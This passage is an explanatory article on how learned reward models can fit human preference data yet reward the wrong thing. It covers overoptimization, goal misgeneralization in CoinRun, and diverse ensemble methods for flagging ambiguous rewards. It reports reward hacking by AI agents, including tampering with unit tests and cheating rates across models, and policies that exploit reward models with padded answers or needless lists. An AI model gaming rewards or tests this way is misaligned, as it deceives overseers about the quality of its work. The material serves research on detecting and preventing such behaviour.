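# Diverse reward model ensembles for detecting ambiguous or exploitable rewards

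## How a learned reward can fit the data and still be wrong

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train or steer a language model. They use this method because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or truthful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. However, many scoring rules fit any finite set of choices, and some of those rules are bad. A diverse reward model ensemble is one attempt to deal with this problem. Engineers train several reward models that all fit the human choices, push them to differ on other responses, and treat an output as suspect when their scores diverge.

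### From human choices to a trained model

The wider procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as three steps: people give feedback, a reward model learns to imitate that feedback, and an optimizer changes the language model so that its outputs score well.

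Feedback is usually collected by having a pretrained language model write two responses to the same prompt and asking an annotator to mark the better one. These judgments are noisy, and Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% in three well-known projects.

To turn choices into numbers, most systems use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and treats each choice as an unreliable comparison of two scores. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

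$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the paper that popularised the method, offers chess ratings as a comparison: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

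$$L = -\sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

over all labelled pairs. A pair on which the model gives the human choice 88% adds about 0.13 to this loss, while a pair it gets backwards with equal confidence adds about 2.1. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The raw scores of two reward models are therefore not comparable until someone puts them on a common scale.

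The language model in training is the policy. In the third step a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), repeatedly samples responses and shifts the policy towards those with high reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For a prompt x and response y, the quantity to maximize is then

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)}$$

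where π is the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. Casper and colleagues note that language models without this penalty often end up producing nonsensical text that scores well.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model that requires no further training of the policy. The policy writes n responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. This also moves the output away from the starting model, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 responses and about 10 for 60,000.

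### When more reward means a worse answer

The learned score is a proxy reward: it stands in for the true quality of a response, which developers care about but can rarely measure at scale. Experimenters therefore use a stronger score, called the gold reward, to represent true quality. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled the response it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of these pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies, by reinforcement learning and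 by best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The gold score rose, peaked and then declined.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and further selection lowers the gold reward. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before testing it at n = 60,000, so its fit to the later data was a prediction. Larger proxies had a smaller b. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

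At any given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. This result may depend on the training settings. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, but it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from safe ones.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the gold reward falls, instead of levelling off, mostly because optimization carries responses outside the range of the training data, where the proxy's rule no longer tracks quality. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. They report having seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one was wanted. If the proxy were instead the gold reward plus independent random noise, either normally distributed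 or small and bounded, selecting on the proxy would waste some effort on lucky noise, but the gold reward would still rise. Their gold reward is itself a language model with a scoring layer, and they name correlation between reward models as one reason the results might not carry over to human judges.

Collecting more labels reduces the problem only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. When log M is the smaller, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, which means raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power. The theory behind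 this formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the quality of each response as an independent draw, so a comparison gives no information about other responses, whereas real reward models generalize. The formula still fitted the experiments closely, with R² between 97% and 99%.

Training the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, does not remove the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also described the results of these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard.

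Reward hacking, the broader term for scoring well without doing the intended task, was still common in some models in late 2026 and rare in others. The safety company Gray Swan tested AI agents in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Another benchmark, CheatBench, gave rates from 11% to 78% (IT Brew, *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*), so the measured rate depends a good deal on the test.

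Much of this reward hacking involves no learned reward model. IT Brew connects it to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward depends on an outcome a program can check. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists unit tests alongside user ratings as proxies that models learn to satisfy in unintended ways. An agent that tampers with a unit test is exploiting code, whereas reward model ensembles apply to cases where the score comes from a network trained on preferences.

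### Two rewards, one set of labels

Preference data underspecify a reward when several reward functions fit the data equally well but disagree about responses outside the data. Each of these functions is called a reward hypothesis.

A company collects 50,000 pairs of answers to factual questions. In every pair, the more accurate answer is also the longer one, perhaps because the accurate answers come from a stronger model that gives fuller explanations. The annotators always choose the more accurate answer. The rules "prefer the more accurate answer" and "prefer the longer answer" therefore both explain all 50,000 choices.

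If the chosen answer in every pair leads by two points on accuracy and two points on length, a reward model that scores only accuracy gives each human choice a probability of 88%. So does a model that scores only length, or any blend with weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on length, because 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2 for any w. All these models therefore have the same Bradley–Terry loss. A held-out test set from the same source cannot distinguish them, and neither could another 50,000 pairs collected in the same way. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that many reward functions can fit the feedback even with unlimited training data.

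The tie breaks when a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one. The correct answer leads by two points on accuracy and trails by two on length, so a blend with weight w on accuracy puts it ahead by 4w − 2. The model gives the correct answer an 88% chance of being preferred with all the weight on accuracy, 50% with an even blend, and 12% with all the weight on length. Best-of-n sampling worsens the problem for a reward model that relies on length, because it would select the longest of a thousand candidates, which is not much like the answers in the labelled pairs.

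The labels don't determine w, so it depends on which features are easy for the network to learn. Length is easy to detect, while judging accuracy takes knowledge of the subject. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives some evidence for this, reporting that smaller models extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length. In the same paper, adding a length correction to the training objective did not stop overoptimization and may have made it worse, which suggests that correcting for one known shortcut is not enough.

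An ensemble, a group of models that do the same job and whose outputs can be averaged or compared, seems a natural way to expose the tie. In 2017, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used an ensemble in which each reward predictor was trained on a random resampling of the labelled comparisons, and the predictors' outputs were normalized and averaged. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used what is now the usual method for language models. They trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings and changed only the random seed, which alters the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Such groups are standard ensembles. Casper and colleagues suggest tracking disagreement within an ensemble as a possible warning of overoptimization.

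In the accuracy example, this recipe can fail because all five networks start from the same pretrained model and train on the same pairs, so they may all learn to rely on length. If all five settle near w = 0, they will agree that the long wrong answer beats the short correct one, and neither averaging nor a check for disagreement will reveal the error. To expose the ambiguity, at least one member would have to score accuracy and another length, and changing the seed does not specifically encourage this.

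### The coin and the right-hand wall

The best-known real instance of such a tie comes from CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In the original version, a character starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for getting past obstacles to collect a single coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

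CoinRun differs from the case of a faulty reward model because its reward was correct throughout, and the agent learned to pursue the wrong objective. But the problem has the same structure as the one with accuracy and length, because "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, and training favoured the easier of the two. Langosco and colleagues also considered that the agent might be heading for a tall wall facing left, and needed further experiments before they preferred "go right" as the explanation. An engineer who lists the hypotheses by hand can easily miss one.

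Breaking the correlation in just 2% of the training levels, by placing the coin randomly, made the agents miss it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Real preference data probably contain some short accurate answers too, and even a few could help. This remedy assumes that someone knows which correlation to break, or breaks it by chance.

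In *$100/$50 rewards for good references*, Stuart Armstrong (2021) asked LessWrong readers for a method that needed no such knowledge. He wanted a neural network design that would produce both the coin reward and the go-right reward from the game data alone. The method could not start from a ready-made list of reward functions and eliminate the ones that failed, or from a list of features that already included the coin and the right-hand side. He offered $50 for the first relevant reference and $100 for the best.

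In one reply, Oliver Daniels pointed to the 2017 ensemble and doubted that it would be diverse enough. Daniels wrote that ordinary "predictive" measures of diversity, which compare the models' outputs, probably would not help, because a coin model and a right-wall model predict the same reward throughout the training distribution. Comparing the networks' internal representations might work better.

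The objection is correct for the training levels. Two models that both fit the labels there must agree, and a training loss that forced them to disagree would make at least one of them wrong. But the objection does not apply to levels where the coin has moved, because the two hypotheses predict different rewards there. An algorithm can measure that difference without knowing which prediction is right. Losses that train for disagreement rely on unlabelled data of this sort.

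Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) later reported a system that did what Armstrong had asked for in the post. They let an agent explore 50 *CoinRun* levels with displaced coins, without any reward information. An algorithm called ACE then produced two reward hypotheses, one for the coin and one for going right, and a person looked at an image typical of each and picked the coin. After further training on that reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for an agent with standard training and 55.5% for a crude baseline that always moved right. An agent that maximized the average of the two hypotheses, with no human choice between them, collected it in 65.4%.

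These figures are encouraging, but some of the improvement may come from training, because the ACE agent trained for 100,000 steps on levels with displaced coins and the standard agent did not. ACE was also proprietary, and the paper reports the algorithm's output but not how it found the two hypotheses.

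## Ambiguity, noise, conflicting values and exploitable errors

Two reward models that score a response differently may have learned different goals, such as getting the coin and going right in *CoinRun*. Their scores can also differ for other reasons, and an engineer cannot identify the cause from the spread in scores alone. The cause determines whether more labels would help and what to do with the response in the meantime.

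### Four causes of disagreement

The labels may not determine the intended reward, and diverse ensembles target this ambiguity. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured it with 25 reward models per task. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training distribution, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when each model picked the best of 16 new responses, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time in both summarization and dialogue. More pairs from the same source would not settle such a disagreement, but a few labels on pairs that the models rank differently could. Until someone collects those labels, it is sensible to distrust the score or ask a person.

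Training is also random. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports retraining a reward model with five seeds and testing it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The overall score varied by only about 0.011, but the variation reached 0.072 on a part that tests fine distinctions. More labels usually reduce this variation, although averaging several runs or training for longer is cheaper. Chance and ambiguity overlap, because a seed can make a lasting difference only where the labels don't determine the answer. Disagreement reflects ambiguity if the models have learned different rules that somebody might actually intend, such as rewarding accuracy or length, and chance if they differ in ways that another seed would change.

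Labels are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where they had first called one response slightly better. As a rough model, if each person has a fixed preference and reports the wrong one 20% of the time, two answers would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 68%. A majority vote of five such answers would be wrong only about 6% of the time, so repeating labels on the same pair would reduce noise. This assumes that people have stable preferences, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives some reason to doubt. In two widely used datasets, the same annotators often gave closely similar items scores at least 15 points apart.

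Finally, annotators may want different things. Two models were asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One wrote 356 words and the other wrote 53, and annotators disagreed about which response was better. More labels would measure their disagreement more precisely but wouldn't remove it. Someone has to decide whether to follow the majority, set a fixed policy, have the model ask a clarifying question, or adapt to each person, such as by reweighting an ensemble's heads for one user.

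Reward models in an ensemble can agree perfectly even when their training labels are noisy or reflect conflicting values. If 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A's score is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than B's, and every model trained on those votes has this target. The target would be the same if everybody preferred A but chose B by mistake 40% of the time. Statisticians call uncertainty from limited data epistemic and variability in the labels aleatoric. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, treats ensemble spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Noise and conflicting values affect the spread mainly when the models train on different votes.

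### What divides annotators

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets that keep each annotator's judgment. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

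| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and hallucinations | 14% | 24% |

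Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and shouldn't be treated as noise. The table supports them, since errors account for a minority of cases. However, they inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and a plausible reason for disagreement doesn't prove that annotators would give the same answer twice. Four annotators who shared one preference but misreported it 20% of the time would fail to be unanimous on 59% of pairs, well above the 39% in MultiPref. That error rate comes from a different task and may not apply here. Still, asking the same people again can separate differences in preference from carelessness in a way that counting split votes cannot.

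How disagreement is measured also matters. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes two groups of annotators who judged the same 209 pairs and agreed on 70% of them. They made opposite choices on only 4.5%, so most of their differences were between a preference and a tie. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes deleting quality ratings that contradict the recorded preference and modeling the remaining variation as a distribution. This only partly separates error from opinion, because a careless vote that happens to be consistent would not be removed.

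### Reward models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues found that single-score reward models gave one response a large lead even when annotators disagreed, although training on every vote should in principle keep that lead small. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5, gave its preferred response an average lead of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie.

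They then checked whether a small lead could at least identify the contested pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one, where 0.5 is chance. Every single-score model they tried had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on all the votes instead of the majority label made little difference. Identifying contested pairs this way is hard partly because a small lead can mean either that the responses are equally good or that people are divided about them.

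Language models used as judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. Experimenters often use such judges as the gold reward, so on contested pairs that reward may reflect only one side's preferences.

Zhang and colleagues instead propose a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response. Their mean-variance version treats the reward as a normal distribution. A difference in reward below 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. The model learns means and variances that reproduce the annotators' mix of answers, and a pair looks contested when the means are close relative to the standard deviations. This version raised AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 without making its preference predictions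 less accurate. Another version, which predicts the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Even at 0.648, the detector ranks a contested pair below an agreed one about a third of the time.

Learning a variance from comparisons has a further difficulty, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set out. If responses A and B have mean rewards r and standard deviations s, the probability that a person prefers A is

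$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves this probability unchanged, so pairwise choices alone cannot fix the size of the variance. Fang and colleagues add two coarse labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response clears the low one with 84% of people and the high one with 50%. Only a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 fit both figures. They report better reward models and better trained policies on four datasets. In their experiments the extra labels came from other reward models or language-model judges, so errors in those systems can carry over into the learned variance.

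Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, took the idea of preserving disagreement into reinforcement learning. Their language model assigns a probability to each possible label, and training rewards it for matching the annotators:

$$R = \tilde{H}(p)\,\left[1 - D_{JS}(\hat{p}, p)\right]$$

Here p is the share of annotators choosing each label and p̂ is the model's prediction. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The weight H̃ ranges from 0 for a unanimous item to 1 for an even split, and is meant to make contested items count more.

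On ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the distance fell from 0.477 with majority labels to 0.181. Without the weight it was 0.192, so most of the gain came from training on the full distribution. On GoEmotions, an emotion dataset, the weight made the distance slightly worse. The weight may also not work as intended, because the training algorithm standardizes rewards among the outputs sampled for each item. Those outputs all share one weight, so it nearly cancels. The main exception is a unanimous item, whose rewards all become zero. SHALA-LLM shows that a model can learn how people divide over a fixed set of labels, but Wu and colleagues did not test open-ended responses, which preference reward models have to score.

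### Ten heads on one frozen model

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report a large spread among ten reward models, even though the models shared a network and training data. They first trained Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, with one reward head on about 50,000 preference pairs. A reward head is a list of 2,048 weights that converts the network's internal representation of a response into a score. They then froze the network, added nine more heads, and trained all ten on the same pairs for half a pass through the data.

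The heads gave widely different scores to a correct answer about who created Superman. On four parts of RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of accepted and rejected responses, the average variance of the ten scores was above 4. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, and scores ran from 1 to 20.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the spread to limited data and random optimization, and conclude it reflects real differences in learned preferences. A companion paper, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024), gives figures that weaken this conclusion. It compares the variance of the accepted response's score with the variance of its lead over the rejected response. If the heads' errors on the two responses were independent and equally large, the lead would have twice the variance of a single score. The last column compares the lead's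 observed variance with that benchmark.

| Part of RewardBench | Variance of score | Variance of lead | Share of variance expected under independence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 28% |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 8% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 14% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 1% |

Most of the spread therefore disappears when the heads compare two answers to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores can differ from prompt to prompt, so shifting all of a model's scores by the same amount won't remove it. They instead added a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

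The short training run may explain the offsets. Whatever two responses share, such as their topic, cancels out of the loss and so does little to change the head. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 2,060 steps, the optimizer would typically move each weight by no more than about 0.02. Random starting weights in a layer of this size are often about that large. If the nine new heads started with such weights, much of their spread could come from initialization.

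The remaining variance in the leads may or may not reflect ambiguity. One head may prefer the accepted response by eight points and another by five, so their leads differ even though they agree on the winner. Heads that differ only in scale would vary most on pairs with a large gap in quality, which might be why the ordinary Chat pairs show more variance than the Chat-Hard ones. The evidence points mostly to chance, but the cause of the rest is uncertain. A better test would train ten new heads, count how often they reverse each other's choices, and check whether the same responses cause problems again.

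Differences left over from random initialization can still indicate missing data, though they don't reveal any particular competing goal. *RewardUQ* trains one ensemble with a penalty for moving heads away from their random starting weights, to preserve these differences wherever the labels don't make the heads agree.

Banerjee and colleagues also used their variance estimates to train GPT-2 policies. The share of policies that were worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%, while the average reward did not change significantly. However, their method multiplies the penalty for moving away from the starting model by the variance. If typical variances during training were near 4, the penalty was about four times as strong as in the comparison runs, and that alone might explain much of the improvement.

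### Ambiguous or exploitable

Even when disagreement reflects ambiguity, the response may be harmless. A response is ambiguous if reward hypotheses that fit the labels score it differently, and exploitable if the proxy reward scores it well above its true quality. In practice an engineer can observe only whether the trained members disagree, so the table below uses disagreement as the test of ambiguity. The proxy is one member of the ensemble, and the others are used to check it.

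| | Proxy overrates the response | Proxy scores it about right |
|---|---|---|
| **Members disagree** | An off-topic reply that the proxy likes and other members mark down | A short, correct answer that the proxy scores on accuracy and another member marks down for its length |
| **Members agree** | A long reply that never answers the question, which every member scores well | "Paris", in reply to a question about the capital of France, which every member scores well |

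Eisenstein and colleagues show real model outputs matching both examples in the left column. Disagreement is a useful warning about the off-topic reply, and averaging the members' scores lowers its reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a similar effect in a simple simulated environment, where single reward networks gave spuriously high rewards in unfamiliar situations and ensembles tended to reduce them. Disagreement about the short, correct answer is a false alarm, and penalizing all disagreement would teach the policy to avoid such answers.

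The long, unresponsive reply is the most dangerous of the four, because no measure of disagreement can detect an error that every member makes equally. Optimization also makes such replies more common, since every member gives them a high reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several patterns of this kind after reinforcement learning, even when the ensemble members were pretrained from different seeds. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained against the ensemble, and also became much longer when it was trained against individual members. Preferred summaries in the human data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, so the reward models had greatly exaggerated a weak tendency. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses used a list format, which gave no clear reason to favour lists. After training, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble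 and for three of its five members, which had learned to reward lists.

More diversity could help with the lists. A reward model whose scores don't depend on format would fit the human choices about equally well, and an ensemble with enough such models would disagree about a needless list. More diversity cannot help when the labels favour the error. If annotators consistently choose a confident false answer over a hesitant true one because they cannot check the facts, every reward model that fits their choices will overrate the false answer.

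## Training reward models to disagree where labels are silent

Ordinary training has no mechanism for finding both a reward model that favours lists and one that ignores them. Disagreement training adds one. Every member of the ensemble still has to predict the human choices, and the loss also penalizes members for giving the same answers on examples that nobody has labelled:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{agreement}}$$

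The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. With λ = 0, the loss is the one Coste and colleagues used to train their standard ensemble.

The labelled examples are the source data, and the unlabelled ones are the target data. Two rules that agree on the source data, such as getting the coin and going right in *CoinRun*, can disagree on the target data before anyone labels it.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced one method of this kind, DivDis. D-BAT and ACE are closely related methods. The three differ mainly in how often they push ensemble members to disagree. This difference matters a great deal for reward models, because two plausible rewards may conflict on half of the target data or on only a tenth of it.

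### Preference pairs as a classification task

All three methods began as ways to train classifiers, and none of the original papers includes a reward model trained on preference pairs. The nearest precedent is Armstrong and colleagues' *CoinRun* system, which found two reward hypotheses using unlabelled game levels. The published experiments therefore don't test the adaptation to preference pairs described here.

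The adaptation itself is simple. Choosing between two responses is a classification task with two categories, "first response wins" and "second response wins". On an unlabelled pair with responses A and B, a head with reward function r predicts that A wins with probability

$$p = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where σ, the sigmoid function, is the curve in the Bradley–Terry formula. The usual classification loss on the labelled pairs is therefore the loss that reward models already use. Only the term for the unlabelled pairs is new.

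DivDis measures diversity by the statistical independence of the heads' predictions, which the order of the two responses can distort. Suppose a database always lists the longer response first. A head that scores length would then predict "first" on every pair. A constant prediction is statistically independent of any other, so DivDis would count this head as perfectly diverse whatever the other heads did. Including every target pair in both orders removes the problem. Swapping the responses changes the probability p that the first is preferred to 1 − p, so each head's average probability for "first" is exactly one half. Shuffling the order at random has nearly the same effect in a large batch.

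The mix rate is the share of target pairs on which the competing hypotheses give different answers. In the length and accuracy example, it is the share of pairs in which the shorter response is more accurate. The labelled data in that example contains no such pairs.

### DivDis: independent predictions

DivDis trains several heads together on one shared network. Written for preference pairs, its loss is

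$$\sum_i L_{\text{BT}}(r_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat{y}_i; \hat{y}_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss of each head on the labelled pairs. In the other two terms, ŷ is the winner a head predicts on a target pair, and the developer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

The middle term is the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's:

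$$I(\hat{y}_1; \hat{y}_2) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p_1(a)\,p_2(b)}$$

Here a and b each stand for "first" or "second". The joint probability p(a, b) is the share of target pairs on which head 1 predicts a and head 2 predicts b. The marginals p₁(a) and p₂(b) are the overall shares for each head. The sum is zero when the two heads' predictions are independent. During training, the algorithm estimates these shares by multiplying the heads' predicted probabilities and averaging over a batch.

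The last term compares each head's marginal label distribution with an expected distribution p(y), often the label distribution of the source data. It discourages a head from giving every target example the same label, which would make the head independent of the others without learning anything. If the target set includes every preference pair in both orders, the marginals are always 50–50, so this term has no effect.

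Lee and colleagues chose to make the heads' predictions independent rather than opposite, because opposite predictions don't guarantee that two heads use different features. A head could fit the labels and then output the exact opposite of another head on the target data. For example, a reward model that scores longer responses higher and one that scores shorter responses higher disagree on every pair of unequal length, yet both depend only on length.

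With both orders included, the mutual information depends on a single number. If d is the average probability that the two heads pick different winners, then

$$I = \ln 2 - H(d), \qquad H(d) = -d\ln d - (1-d)\ln(1-d)$$

H is the entropy of a binary variable that equals 1 with probability d. The mutual information is zero only at d = 0.5 and reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) when the heads always agree or always disagree.

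Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) object to this symmetry in *Agree to Disagree*. They argue that two models with exactly opposite predictions are as different as they can be, yet mutual information counts them as having no diversity. They also point out that mutual information describes a whole set of predictions, so estimating it takes a large batch, whereas a penalty computed on each example can work with a small batch.

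A reward model head can also satisfy the DivDis loss by giving equal scores to both responses in every target pair. It then predicts 50% each time, so d is 0.5 and the mutual information is zero whatever the other head predicts. Such a head fits the labels but doesn't rank the unlabelled responses, where a second reward hypothesis is most needed. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) raise the related problem that DivDis has no term favouring confident predictions. They argue that such a term helps to separate real concepts from blends of them.

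### D-BAT: contradicting an earlier model

D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, is the method of Pagliardini and colleagues. It trains one model normally, freezes it, and trains another to fit the same labels while contradicting the frozen model on the target data. For reward models, the new member minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{labelled}} L_{\text{BT}}(r_2) \; - \; \alpha \sum_{\text{target}} \log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big)\Big]$$

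N is the number of labelled pairs, α is the weight on disagreement, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the frozen model and the new model assign to the first response winning. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models pick different winners if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. A third member would be trained to disagree with both earlier models, with the penalty averaged over them.

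Suppose both models give the same response an 88% probability of winning, which corresponds to a two-point lead in score. They would pick different winners 21% of the time, for a penalty of 1.56. If they favour opposite responses with the same confidence, the chance rises to 79% and the penalty falls to 0.24. The penalty is 0.69 if either model scores the two responses equally, so D-BAT discourages the equal scores that DivDis permits. The penalty for agreement also grows with confidence, reaching about 9.3 when both models favour the same response by ten points.

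The justification for D-BAT is a worst-case argument that assumes the true reward is one of the functions that fit the labelled data. The frozen model's error on the target data is its disagreement with the true reward, so the error cannot exceed the model's disagreement with whichever of these functions disagrees with it most. D-BAT searches for that function. If even that function mostly agrees with the frozen model, the frozen model must be mostly right on the target data. In practice the argument holds only approximately, because the search may miss the function that disagrees most and the labels contain errors.

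Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the method works in a simple case. Two features, such as colour and shape, both predict the label perfectly in the source data, and the target data contain only examples where the features conflict. If the frozen model uses colour, the D-BAT loss is lowest when the new model uses shape. Similarly, if a frozen reward model scores length and the target set contains only short correct answers paired with long wrong ones, the new model would learn to score accuracy.

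Training the models one after another is slower than training them together, but Pagliardini and colleagues found joint training unstable. It also tended to produce two complicated rules and lose the simplest, which may well be the right one. They had to vary α from 1 down to 0.000001, with smaller values for large networks, which could more easily find a way to disagree without learning a new feature. Reward models are far larger than the networks in these experiments, so α will probably need careful tuning.

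D-BAT also uses a separate network for each member, so each new reward model requires another training run. But a later member can learn new features, whereas heads on a shared, frozen network can use only the features it already represents.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, reduce computation by training all members in parallel, comparing one random pair of members per batch and updating only the last two layers. Their method also needs no target data, because it encourages disagreement on labelled examples that the ensemble finds hard. Each example's weight is its loss divided by the square of the batch's average loss, so an example with a loss of 1 in a batch that averages 0.5 gets a weight of 4. This approach is questionable for preference data, where hard pairs are often mislabelled or ones that annotators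 disagreed on. The members would then learn to disagree about label errors and matters of taste, and their training might never include the kind of responses that a new policy generates.

### ACE: disagreement on a limited share of pairs

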